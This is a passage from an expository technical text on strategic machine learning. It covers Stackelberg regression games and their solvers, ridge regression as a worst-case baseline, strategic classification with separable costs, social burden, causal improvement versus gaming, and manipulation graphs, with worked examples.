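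The learner can do even better with a rule that fits honest data badly. At $w=100$ the error is about 45,000 on honest data but 0.0005 after manipulation. The providers now report features of about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, which encode their true labels. Larger weights bring the error still closer to zero, so there is no best rule. These results assume that providers know their own labels and respond exactly as the formula predicts.

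### How to find the best rule

Bishop and colleagues found a way to reach the best rule without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the genuine inputs, and collect the labels and the wishes into vectors $y$ and $z$. With the providers' response substituted in, the learner's total squared error is

$$\frac{\|Xw-y+\alpha(z-y)\|^2}{(1+\alpha)^2},\qquad \|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha .$$

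This is a fractional program because it minimises a ratio. Treating $\alpha$ as a separate variable makes both the numerator $N$ and the denominator $D$ quadratic. The condition on the right relates $\alpha$ to $w$.

The next step replaces the ratio with a series of yes-or-no tests. For a trial value $q$, let $F(q)$ be the smallest possible value of $N-qD$. If $F(q)$ is negative, some rule has a total error below $q$. If $F(q)$ is positive, no rule does, and $F(q)$ is zero when $q$ is the best attainable error. The algorithm can therefore find the best error by bisection, starting with the interval from 0 to $\|y\|^2$, the error of always predicting zero. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the best error. In the three-point example, the interval runs from 0 to 14, and 15 tests locate the best total error, 0.056, to within 0.001.

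Computing $F(q)$ is still awkward, because the condition $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$ describes a curved surface, and a quadratic function can have several local minima on such a surface. A result called the S-lemma removes the difficulty. Let $f=N-qD$ and $h=\|w\|^2-\gamma\alpha$. The S-lemma says that $f\ge\tau$ at every point where $h=0$ if and only if there is a single number $\lambda$ for which

$$f-\tau+\lambda h\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{everywhere.}$$

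One direction is obvious, since the extra term vanishes wherever $h=0$. The other direction is surprising and relies on having only one quadratic constraint.

A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix built from its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. The largest $\tau$ that meets this condition equals $F(q)$, and finding it is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves reliably. With enough bisection steps, the learner can compute the globally best error to any desired accuracy and recover the rule that achieves it.

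### Faster methods

Bisection has to solve a semidefinite program at each step, which is slow when there are many features. In the tests in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), bisection solved about 30 of these programs per run. The paper shows that $q$ can be one of the unknowns in the semidefinite program, so solving a single program is enough. It then simplifies that program to a second-order cone program, a kind of convex problem that takes less computation to solve. The simplification requires one spectral decomposition, which computes all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix.

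On artificial data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues describe the cone program as more than 20,000 times faster than bisection. That figure excludes the 0.41 seconds for the spectral decomposition. Including it makes the speedup a little under 10,000-fold.

A year later, a change of variables made the problem look much simpler. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss via Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, defined

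$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

These satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, so every rule corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The error no longer contains a fraction and becomes an ordinary least-squares expression in $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$. In the three-point example, the sphere is a circle. The good rule, $w=0.75$, is at $(0.96,-0.28)$, and the poor one, $w=-3$, is at $(-0.6,0.8)$. The point $(0,1)$ represents infinitely large weights, under which every provider gets exactly the prediction it wants.

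Fast methods for such problems already existed. Their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data, so they help most with sparse data, such as word counts. With 7,500 examples, 15,000 features and one in 10,000 entries nonzero, the cone program took 142 seconds, including the decomposition, and the fastest sphere method took 0.014 seconds.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented another algorithm for the sphere version in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. It alternates between two easy steps, a least-squares step that ignores the sphere and a projection back onto it, and keeps a running correction for the gap between the two. The least-squares step uses the same matrix every time, so the algorithm needs to factorise it only once. With 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, again very sparse, it took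 0.68 seconds, against 1.35 for the best 2022 method. With 90,000 examples it was slower, at 9.0 seconds against 2.8, and it was often slower on data without zeros too.

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues does not always find the global optimum, contrary to the paper's title. They argue that any point where it settles must be the global optimum, but in the three-point example it can settle near $w=-3$, which is not. This happens when it starts at $w=-1$ with its tuning parameter at 5, a value within the range they used. In their tests on real data, the error was always within about 0.01% of the cone program's, so the problem may be rare in practice. A user can also check the answer using an eigenvalue condition from Wang and colleagues, which the global optimum satisfies and the point near $-3$ does not.

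The original bisection method finishes within seconds for an insurer with a thousand customers and a dozen features, so the faster methods matter mainly for text and other data with thousands of features.

### Ridge regression as the worst-case method

To show the benefit of modelling aims, Bishop and colleagues needed a worst-case method to compare with, and they chose ridge regression. This is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

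$$\min_w\ \|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

It counts as a worst-case method because of a theorem by El Ghaoui and Lebret. Suppose that an adversary may add any matrix $\Delta$ to the inputs, as long as its total size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $\rho$. The worst it can do is

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\|(X+\Delta)w-y\|=\|Xw-y\|+\rho\|w\| .$$

The adversary's power appears as a penalty on the length of $w$, and minimising the right-hand side gives the same rule as ridge regression with a suitable $\lambda$.

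That equivalence holds only for the $\lambda$ that matches the adversary's budget. In the three-point example, the worst-case rule is $w=1$ for every budget below about 3.7, which corresponds to no penalty. But a penalty of about 4.7 produces $w=0.75$, almost exactly the rule that comes from modelling the providers' aim. Someone who tuned the penalty on manipulated data would find this penalty without knowing anything about $z$. The rule that models the providers' aim only shrinks the weight when there is a single feature, but with many features it can also change the direction of $w$, which a ridge penalty does only in a fixed way.

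So the comparison depends on how Bishop and colleagues chose the penalty. For each value of $\gamma$, they used cross-validation to choose from eight penalties between 0.00001 and 1,000. Neighbouring penalties differ by a factor of about 14, and a finer grid might have narrowed the gap. The researchers do not say whether they compared the penalties on honest or manipulated data.

### The insurance and wine experiments

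The main experiment used the records of 1,338 people. The features included age, body mass index, region and smoking status, and the label was the person's medical costs, which ranged from $1,000 to $63,000. Following a design from *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018), Bishop and colleagues gave each customer a target prediction below the true cost, by $100 for modest customers and $300 for severe ones. They trained each method on nine-tenths of the data, let simulated customers in the remaining tenth respond optimally, and measured the error, repeating this with each tenth held out in turn.

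Their method had the lowest error at every $\gamma$ they tried, up to 1. With modest customers and $\gamma$ above 0.4, its predictions were on average at least $45 more accurate than those of ridge regression. With severe customers and $\gamma$ above 0.5, the difference was at least $120. The third method, Brückner and Scheffer's approach with a solver that can stop at local minima, was erratic at higher values of $\gamma$.

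A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked how to interpret the size of the errors. Bishop and colleagues measured costs in hundreds of dollars, and with modest customers the mean squared errors stayed below 1.8, so a typical error was under about $135 on bills of up to $63,000. No linear rule could predict honest customers' medical costs that closely from their age, weight and smoking habits.

The coded message from the earlier example probably explains this result. Each simulated customer knows her true cost and steers the prediction to $100 below it, so the manipulated data reveals the cost almost exactly. A learner that predicted what each customer wanted would be wrong by only $100. Real customers can't do this, because they don't know their future medical bills. The experiment confirms that the algorithm solves the game correctly, but the dollar figures don't show how much an insurer would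 save.

The wine experiment mostly avoids this problem. It covers 1,599 red wines with 11 measurements each and a rating out of 10. A producer is satisfied with any rating at or above a threshold $t$, so $z=\max(y,t)$. All wines that deserve less than $t$ have the same target, so the target can't be used to tell them apart. With a threshold of 6 and $\gamma$ above 0.1, modelling the producers' aim gave predictions at least 0.1 points more accurate than those from ridge regression. With a threshold of 8, the gain was more than one point. This is large for a ten-point scale, but it depends on the assumption that every producer of mediocre wine aims for an 8.

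Wang and colleagues repeated the wine comparison with their own solvers in 2021 and got the same ranking. They also tested the methods on 52,397 blog posts with 281 features. The task was to predict the number of comments, and the simulated source wanted the prediction to be 5 or 10 too low. The methods that find the global optimum again had the lowest error. In all of these tests, the sources that tried to mislead the learner behaved exactly as the learner had assumed.

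#### A simpler method that nobody tried

Bishop and colleagues' rules have the form $w\cdot x$, with no constant term, which makes the insurance problem harder than it needs to be. If a learner can add a constant $b$ that providers cannot alter, and every provider wants a prediction $\delta$ above the truth, the learner can cancel the distortion by lowering the constant of the least-squares rule by $\alpha\delta$.

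In the original three-point example, this gives $w=1$ and $b=-1$. The honest prediction is $x-1$, the providers want $x+1$, and the average of the two is $x$. The error is zero, compared with 0.019 for the best rule without a constant. This correction requires the same knowledge as the full method ($\gamma$ and what the providers want) but no semidefinite program. It would work less well for the wine producers, whose desired predictions differ from the truth by varying amounts. Comparing the full method with this correction would have shown how much of the gain on the insurance data comes from the constant shift alone.

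### Is the model too narrow?

The reviewers liked the mathematics but doubted that it would apply widely. One called the model natural but "narrow in potential application". Another suspected that the comparison with Brückner and Scheffer's method was unfair because that method's results looked "suspiciously bad". The rebuttal satisfied this reviewer about the experiments but not about the importance of the results. The summary of the reviews for Bishop and colleagues' paper also listed the narrow setting as a main concern.

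The older method's poor results are more plausible than they seem. The three-point example has a bad local minimum even with one feature, and a solver that starts on the wrong side will converge to it. Wang and colleagues' repeat of the wine test also supports these results, although it used the same simulated producers.

Some of the restrictions are also milder than they seem. The cost $\gamma\|x-\hat x\|^2$ weights all features equally, whereas a real customer might find it easier to lie about exercise than about age. *Strategic Feature Selection* uses a matrix of costs, so some features can be harder to change than others, and the cost of changing one can depend on changes to another. A learner that knows these costs can rescale the features so that all are weighted equally, then use Bishop and colleagues' method unchanged.

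Other restrictions are harder to remove. The cost formula allows a customer to report being 30% a smoker, which no application form would accept. It also penalizes changes to the data without limiting their size. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) replaces the cost with a limit on how much the altered data may differ from the original, so that nobody can claim a five-year-old house is thousands of years old. The resulting problem no longer has a single best response with a simple formula, and a global optimum is no longer guaranteed.

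The solution also relies on squared losses and linear rules. Bishop and colleagues give a version for nonlinear features, but they cannot guarantee that it finds the best rule. Wei and colleagues still listed nonlinear predictors and other losses as future work in April 2026. The exact methods therefore cannot handle image classifiers or language models.

### What the learner has to know in advance

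The most serious restriction is still that the method needs a sample that records $z$. The experiments avoided this problem by calculating $z$ from $y$. An insurer can check a customer's age and medical records, but no document records the quote she wanted. Data from before the rule came into use doesn't help either, because it shows what people were like but not what predictions they will want.

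The three-point example shows roughly how much a mistake matters. The table compares the rule that ignores manipulation with the rule designed for providers who want $y+1$ at $\gamma=1$.

| What providers actually do | Error at $w=1$ | Error at $w=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Want $y+1$, as assumed | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Report honestly | 0 | 0.29 |
| Want $y-1$ | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Want $y+1$, but changes cost four times as much | 0.04 | 0.13 |
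| Make the worst shift of up to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The designed rule performs best only if the assumption is roughly right. The fourth row shows that knowing which way providers want to push the prediction is not enough, because a learner that underestimates the cost of manipulation corrects for exaggeration that doesn't occur. When that cost is high enough, there is little to correct, and at $\gamma=100$ ordinary least squares has an error of only 0.0001.

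Some providers may also manipulate their data while others don't. Benfield and colleagues allowed for this by splitting the training data into a fixed part and a part that the adversary may alter. They tested the method on wine ratings and on the prices of 414 houses, with simulated sellers who aimed two standard deviations above the true value. On both datasets, the error was lowest when the learner treated two training examples as alterable. As that number grew, the error rose until it was about the same as for ordinary regression. Their formula gives the two parts equal weight whatever their sizes, so the best number of alterable examples isn't an estimate of how many providers will cheat. The method's benefit can disappear if the learner sets this number wrong, and a learner with only clean data has no obvious way to choose it.

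A learner that is unsure of $z$ can use a probability distribution over possible aims in place of a known aim, as *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) did seven years before the verified-data model. Bishop and colleagues suggested learning $z$ over time instead, by updating the learner's beliefs about providers as their data comes in. This would remove the need for a sample that records everyone's wishes, but the learner would have to infer those wishes from data that the providers had already altered.

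## People who want to be accepted: strategic classification

Unlike someone haggling over an insurance quote, who has a figure in mind, a loan applicant usually wants only to be approved, and any version of her data that achieves this will do. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the model of this case that gave the field its name.

### Jury and Contestant

They call the learner Jury and the person it classifies Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant has true features $x$, drawn from a fixed distribution $D$, and a true label $h(x)$. After seeing $f$, Contestant presents features $\Delta(x)$ at a cost of $c(x,\Delta(x))$. Staying put is free. The payoffs are

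$$\text{Jury: }\ P_{x\sim D}\big[f(\Delta(x))=h(x)\big],\qquad \text{Contestant: }\ f(\Delta(x))-c(x,\Delta(x)).$$

Jury's payoff depends on whether its decision on the altered features matches the label of the original ones, so accepting an unqualified applicant because she altered her data counts as an error.

A person whom $f$ already accepts has nothing to gain from a change. A rejected person gets −1 by staying and $1-c$ by moving to an accepted point at cost $c$, so she moves only if

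$$1-c>-1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad c<2.$$

The 2 is the gap between the two outcomes. If they were scored 0 and 1, the limit would be 1, as in the cutoff example with loan applicants. At a cost of exactly 2 she is indifferent, and by assumption she stays. Everyone who can reach an accepted point for less than 2 is therefore accepted.

The *strategic maximum* is the best accuracy Jury can reach against such responses. It may be far below 100% even if Jury knows every label. For instance, when all changes are free, Jury can only accept everyone or reject everyone.

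Jury might prefer to keep $f$ secret. Hardt and colleagues don't trust secrecy as a defence, because details leak, outsiders can work out the rule from its decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

### Separable costs

Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books at home, some parents would soon buy books they never read just to get their children in. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. If $g(x)$ is the value of the books in household $x$, the cost to household $x$ of looking like household $y$ is $\max\{0,\,g(y)-g(x)\}$.

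Hardt and colleagues call a cost *separable* if it has the slightly more general form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\ c_2(y)-c_1(x)\},$$

with one number for the destination and one for the starting point. A linear cost, in which each feature has a price per unit, also qualifies if the applicant pays only for the net change. That is a generous assumption, because it lets a family sell some books and spend the money on another feature at no cost.

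With separable costs, who gets in depends on only one property of the classifier $f$, the lowest value $s$ of $c_2$ among the points it accepts. The point with that value costs everybody the least to reach, so a person gets in exactly when $c_1(x)>s-2$. Jury can therefore use the simplest classifier with a given $s$, which accepts everyone whose $c_2$ is at least $s$, and has only that number to learn. The algorithm tries one cutoff for each training example, plus the option of rejecting everyone, counts the errors that would remain after people respond, and keeps the option with the fewest.

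Suppose six pupils' homes contain books worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units, and the pupils with 3, 4 and 6 would do well at the school. If the school sets a cutoff of 4, the pupil with 3 buys one more unit and gets in. The pupil with 2 stays out, because buying two more units would cost as much as acceptance is worth. The school's only mistake is accepting the pupil with 5, and any other cutoff would lead to more mistakes.

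A rule that accepted exactly the values 3, 4 and 6 would classify these pupils perfectly if none of them responded to it. But the pupil with 2 buys one unit and the pupil with 5 gives some books away, so the rule wrongly accepts both.

This also explains a result that surprised Hardt and colleagues. For some classes of rules, finding a good rule ordinarily takes an infeasible amount of computation, even with plenty of data. Their algorithm is fast on those classes too, because people's responses would erase the intricate pattern, so Jury never has to find it. But the algorithm only guarantees that Jury gets close to the strategic maximum. If the qualified people are scattered in a complicated way, that maximum is low, and the rule the algorithm quickly finds will perform poorly even though it is close to the best available.

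### Why general costs are hard

Sometimes applicants can change their features in any of $k$ ways, each with its own separable cost function, and choose the one with the lowest cost. A similar algorithm then searches for $k$ cutoffs at once, in time that grows like $m^k$ for $m$ examples. Any cost function on a finite population can be written this way for some $k$, but that $k$ can grow with the population, which makes the search far too slow.

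Hardt and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary costs, closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, even when Jury knows everyone's label and the costs behave like distances, equal in both directions and never reduced by a detour. Their proof uses only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5, so that for each person some moves are worth making and others are not. If Jury accepts a point, it lets in everyone who finds it worth moving there, qualified or not, so Jury has to find a set of points that attracts the right people.

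The proof shows that this choice is at least as hard as a logic problem called 3SAT. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether all the clauses in a list can hold together, where each clause names three conditions and holds if at least one of them does. Hardt and colleagues construct a population in which Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only by picking one condition from each clause so that no two picks contradict each other. A fast method for Jury would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and 3SAT is NP-hard.

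The theorem concerns a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, five percentage points of the best accuracy.

### The review-spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. They kept the 15 of 60 available features that best separated spam from honest reviews, and assigned each a cost based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing it. They didn't base costs on effort because editing a review is easy, but removing the link to a malicious site defeats the spam's purpose. Seven features, including the numbers of links, phone numbers and email addresses, cost 1 per standard deviation to lower. Four, such as the number of followers, cost 1 to raise. The other four, such as the number of words, cost only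 0.1.

When the cost function is linear, its coefficients measure how hard each feature is to change. The algorithm uses these coefficients as the classifier's weights and uses the labels only to set the cutoff. It therefore gives the most weight to the features of a review that are hardest to fake, which may not be the ones that best predict spam.

Hardt and colleagues compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that ignores gaming. The SVM would do very badly if spammers behaved exactly as the model assumes, so they made the test harder for their own algorithm. In one set of runs, random noise turned the assumed price vector about 23 degrees away from the true one. The true cost also included a squared-distance term that the algorithm left out, and the amount spammers were willing to pay varied. The algorithm still beat the SVM when there was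 only a little gaming. A hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the prices often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

The reviews were real, but the responses were simulated, using price coefficients that Hardt and colleagues call "rather arbitrary". In the simulation, honest reviewers also altered their reviews when the filter would otherwise have rejected them. In practice, few honest reviewers would do this, so a stricter cutoff would block some of them.

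### What a stricter rule costs qualified people

Early work on adversarial classification used zero-sum games. Hardt and colleagues thought these games were a poor fit because both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student. Only unqualified applicants want an outcome the learner doesn't. The usual way to keep them out, a higher cutoff, also makes qualified people put in extra effort to pass.

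Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, named this expense the *social burden* of a classifier. It is the average of the least that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

$$B(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\ \Big|\ y=1\Big].$$

In the cutoff example, acceptance is worth 1, a shift costs 5 per unit of score, and everyone with a true score of at least 0.5 is qualified. For cutoffs $t$ between 0.5 and 0.7, the burden is $5(t-0.5)^2$.

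| Cutoff | Error rate | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |

Applicants' total spending is the same at all three cutoffs. At 0.5, all of it comes from unqualified people who get accepted as a result, and at 0.7, all of it comes from qualified people who would not have needed to spend anything to pass a test that no one could game. As the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the first half of the gain in accuracy adds only a quarter of the burden on qualified people.

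Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict between accuracy and the burden on qualified people is general when looking more qualified takes more effort and looking less qualified takes none. Any classifier then amounts to a threshold on the probability that a person is qualified. The most accurate threshold is 0.5 without gaming and rises to some $\tau^* \geq 0.5$ with it, but any gain in accuracy over the 0.5 threshold increases the burden. Thresholds above $\tau^*$ benefit nobody. The choice between 0.5 and $\tau^*$ depends on whose losses matter. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who qualify for aid are least able to spend effort proving it, but every false claim uses up supplies that someone else needs.

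The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same scores, but each shift costs them twice as much. At a cutoff of 0.7, the group's burden is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Its members will raise their scores by at most 0.1, so those qualified members who score between 0.5 and 0.6, a fifth of the group's qualified applicants, are rejected. Milli and colleagues showed that raising the cutoff never narrows such a gap.

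A group can be worse off even when its members can raise their scores as easily as anyone else. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and found that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If each point takes the same effort to gain for every borrower, every rise in the lending threshold therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups. The scores and repayments come from real records, but the effort per point is an assumption, so the study shows which way the gap moves but not how large the burden is for anyone.

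### When the change is real

A student who studies for an entrance exam may deserve to pass by the time she sits it. Under Hardt and colleagues' payoff, admitting her would still count as an error, because the correct decision is defined by what she knew before she studied.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, gave the difference a formal definition. Let $Y$ be a person's true quality and $Y_f$ the quality she would have after responding to $f$. The improvement that $f$ produces is

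$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y_f]-\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If $I(f)$ is positive, the classifier encourages *improvement*. Otherwise it encourages *gaming*, which changes the prediction without raising the quality behind it.

Whether a response is gaming depends on whether the rewarded behaviour causes the quality the decision-maker wants. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source software, and applicants start to contribute more. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but the extra contributions are gaming if better programmers merely tend to contribute more. The employer's past data can look the same in both cases.

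Miller and colleagues proved that a learner who can find classifiers that encourage improvement has solved a causal problem, knowingly or not. Their proof considers a procedure that takes any data and any costs and either finds such a classifier or correctly reports that none exists. This procedure could determine which of two directly linked variables, say contributions and skill, is the cause. The test treats skill as the quality to improve and sets the costs so that people can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds a classifier, contributions affect skill, and if it reports that none exists, skill affects contributions. Repeating the test for every link would reveal the direction of them all, which observational data alone cannot do in general. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Miller and colleagues stress that the task is still possible,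 since a learner can run experiments.

Avoiding non-causal features is neither enough to encourage improvement nor always necessary. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam still encourages study if studying is the easiest way to get a good mark. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) restates the condition from earlier work that a learner can encourage improvement only if some way of improving raises the score more per unit of effort than every way of gaming. If an hour with leaked answers adds more marks than an hour of study, students who care only about marks will choose the answers.

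People's responses to a rule can supply the missing causal evidence. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) describe a university in whose records both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families rent them for the visit day, and cars predict success less well in the next year's data. If it rewards grades, pupils study and do better. They proved that in a linear model, a learner that keeps refitting its rule to such data can recover the true effect of every feature. The learner needs a suitable way to choose among equally good fits, and the changes to features must be real, because the university could not learn whether studying works from grades raised by cheating.

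### Why cautious classifiers do well

In 2025, researchers began to study how accurate a classifier can be if people really improve. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) judge each decision by the person's label after she has responded. In the cutoff example, an applicant who raises her score to 0.5 or more therefore becomes qualified. Each applicant can still shift her score by at most 0.2.

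| Cutoff | Nobody responds | Changes are pretence | Changes are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 10% | 10% |

If the changes are real, every cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 is free of errors. Everyone who gets in is qualified by the time they are admitted, and everyone who was qualified at the start can reach the cutoff. The learner can therefore set the cutoff slightly above the true boundary and no longer has to find it exactly.

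Setting the cutoff below the boundary is much worse. A cutoff of 0.4 is only 0.1 too low, but it misclassifies 30% of applicants. It accepts those between 0.4 and 0.5, and also those between 0.2 and 0.4, who raise their scores to 0.4 but remain unqualified. A wrongly accepted point attracts everyone who can reach it, whereas wrongly rejecting a qualified person does no harm if she can move to an accepted point.

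A cautious learner can use this by setting the cutoff at the lowest score among the qualified people in its sample. That cutoff can't be below 0.5, and the rule makes no errors if the cutoff is at most 0.7. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, 14 examples give a 95% chance of a rule with no errors. If people couldn't improve, more data would bring the error closer to zero but never guarantee that it reached zero.

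Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, worked out when a learner restricted to a given class of rules can rely on this approach. The class needs a finite VC dimension and a most cautious rule for any sample that includes at least one unqualified person. The most cautious rule fits the sample and accepts nobody whom another fitting rule would reject. For single intervals, it is the shortest interval that covers the qualified examples. With pairs of intervals, there may be no such rule. If the qualified examples are at 1, 2 and 3, the gap could lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3, and neither choice is stricter than the other.

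Random errors in the labels make it harder for a learner to be cautious, because a weak student may pass by luck and make a low score look safe. Sharma and Sun found that under several common kinds of label noise, a learner of linear rules can still reach exactly the lowest possible error.

A strict rule also works better with determined applicants if it rewards features that actually cause repayment. A theorem in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* covers cases in which the lender can't see everything that matters. Suppose that applicants with family support can repay a loan if they earn 40 units, and others need 60, but the lender sees only income. If everyone can raise their income by 20, a cutoff of 60 makes no errors, since anyone who earns 60 will repay, and it still makes none if applicants become willing to do more. In the earlier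 example, where applicants only pretend, a cutoff of 0.7 starts to make errors once they can shift by more than 0.2, and its error rate is 10% when they can shift by 0.3.

#### What counts as an error

The zero error rates in the table leave out two things that applicants care about. Attias and colleagues don't count it as an error when a qualified person has to work to pass, although that work is the social burden. Nor do they count the people who could have become qualified but had no reason to try. The error rate is zero with a cutoff of either 0.5 or 0.7, but a fifth of all applicants become qualified at 0.5 and nobody does at 0.7, because no unqualified applicant can reach it. Attias and colleagues showed in a simplified model, where each person can move to a fixed set of neighbouring positions, that a learner with enough data can remove the errors and also give everyone who could become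 qualified an accepted point to aim for.

#### The experiments

Attias and colleagues tested cautious classifiers on three real datasets, covering adult incomes, online students and law students, and on one artificial dataset. They first fitted a decision tree perfectly to each full dataset and treated its answers as the truth, including for people whose features had changed. They then trained neural networks on 70% of the data and simulated the remaining people improving their features to get accepted. The cautious networks, trained with a heavier penalty for wrong acceptances, started with more errors, mostly wrong rejections, but their errors fell quickly once people could improve. On the artificial data, the error sometimes reached zero. Ordinary networks gained little overall from improvement, because many people moved to points that the network wrongly accepted.

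Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, allow for partial success. A person who moves to better features becomes as likely to be qualified as people who had those features in the original population. In one dimension, the best cutoff then lies between the best cutoffs for honest data and for pure gaming. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best gaming-proof linear rule never makes more errors than the best naive one, even though people improve. A learner that can't estimate how much people improve should therefore choose the gaming-proof rule. In the table above, for example, a cutoff of 0.7 makes no errors whether the changes are real or not.

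A gaming-proof classifier also leads fewer people to improve. On income data from a US census survey, a naive classifier led 4,091 simulated people to change their features, and 1,330 of them became qualified. Its error rate was 40.6%. A gaming-proof classifier had an error rate of 19.5%, but only 725 people became qualified. Shrivastava and colleagues designed a method to encourage improvement, and it did better than both classifiers on each measure, with 2,310 newly qualified people and an error rate of 6.4%.

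The law-school data was an exception to the advice about gaming-proof rules. There the gaming-proof classifier had an error rate of 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for the naive one, both adjusted for the very unequal class sizes. The theorem compares the best possible rules, but a rule trained on limited data with an approximate loss may be far from the best.

Both sets of experiments assume that people who acquire better features have truly improved. Attias and colleagues use a decision tree, and Shrivastava and colleagues use probabilities, to judge such people as if they had always had those features. Miller and colleagues call a fixed function from features to true quality "the strongest possible causal model". If the features included the books a child's parents own, either method would count buying books and storing them in the attic as an improvement in the child.

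## Whether learning stays possible when sources respond to the rule

A lender or a school has to learn its rule from a limited number of past cases. With independent samples, the VC dimension determines how many cases it needs. When people respond to the rule, that number can shrink, grow or become infinite, depending on which changes people can make.

### Manipulation graphs

In a *manipulation graph*, each node is a set of features that a person might present, and an arrow from $x$ to $x'$ means that someone with features $x$ can present $x'$ instead. The idea comes from *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021). When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, the graph can also account for costs by leaving out every change that costs more than acceptance is worth. A person whom the rule rejects follows an arrow to an accepted node if there is one, and otherwise changes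 nothing.

Suppose a test has three levels, low, middle and high. Coaching can raise anyone's result by one level without changing their ability, so the graph has arrows from low to middle and from middle to high. Without coaching, half of the applicants are at the low level and unqualified, and the other half are at the middle level and qualified.

| Levels accepted | Error on past data | Who gets in after coaching | Error after coaching |
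|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0% | Low and middle | 50% |
| Middle and high | 0% | Low and middle | 50% |
| High | 50% | Middle | 0% |

Ordinary empirical risk minimisation picks one of the two rules that fit the past data perfectly, but both do no better than a coin toss once applicants respond. The rule that accepts only the high level looks useless on past data, but it makes no errors after coaching, because qualified applicants can reach the high level and unqualified applicants can't.

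Zhang and Conitzer took this example, without the story about coaching, as their case against the ordinary method. Their *incentive-aware* version minimises the error that would remain after everyone has responded:

$$\hat R_{\text{str}}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_{x':\,x_i\to x'}h(x')\ne y_i\Big].$$

Here $h$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and every node has an arrow to itself. Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure for regression follows the same principle. The learner needs honest training data and must know which arrows leave each example.

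A learner might prefer a rule that gives nobody a reason to change their features. In the coaching example, such a rule could accept the middle level only if it also accepted the low one, so its error would be at least 50%. The perfect rule works only because qualified applicants get coaching. Zhang and Conitzer proved that restricting the learner to rules that give no reason to change does not reduce the accuracy it can achieve if the arrows are transitive, meaning that anyone who can reach a node in two steps can also reach it in one. The learner can then replace any rule with one that accepts the same people at their true features.

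### How responses change the amount of data needed

Each rule has a set of people whom it accepts after they respond to it. Zhang and Conitzer call the collection of these sets the effective class, and its VC dimension $\hat d$ replaces the ordinary VC dimension. Incentive-aware minimisation comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule using on the order of $(\hat d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and no method can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

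The effective class can be much simpler than the original. Suppose a bank looks only at savings, and customers can hide money but cannot invent it. If the bank may use any rule, the VC dimension is infinite, and the bank would learn nothing from honest data about amounts it had not seen. Once customers respond, everyone with more than the lowest accepted amount can get accepted, so the bank only has to learn that one number and $\hat d=1$. But the bank can no longer achieve some goals, such as serving only people with low savings, because rich customers can hide money to qualify.

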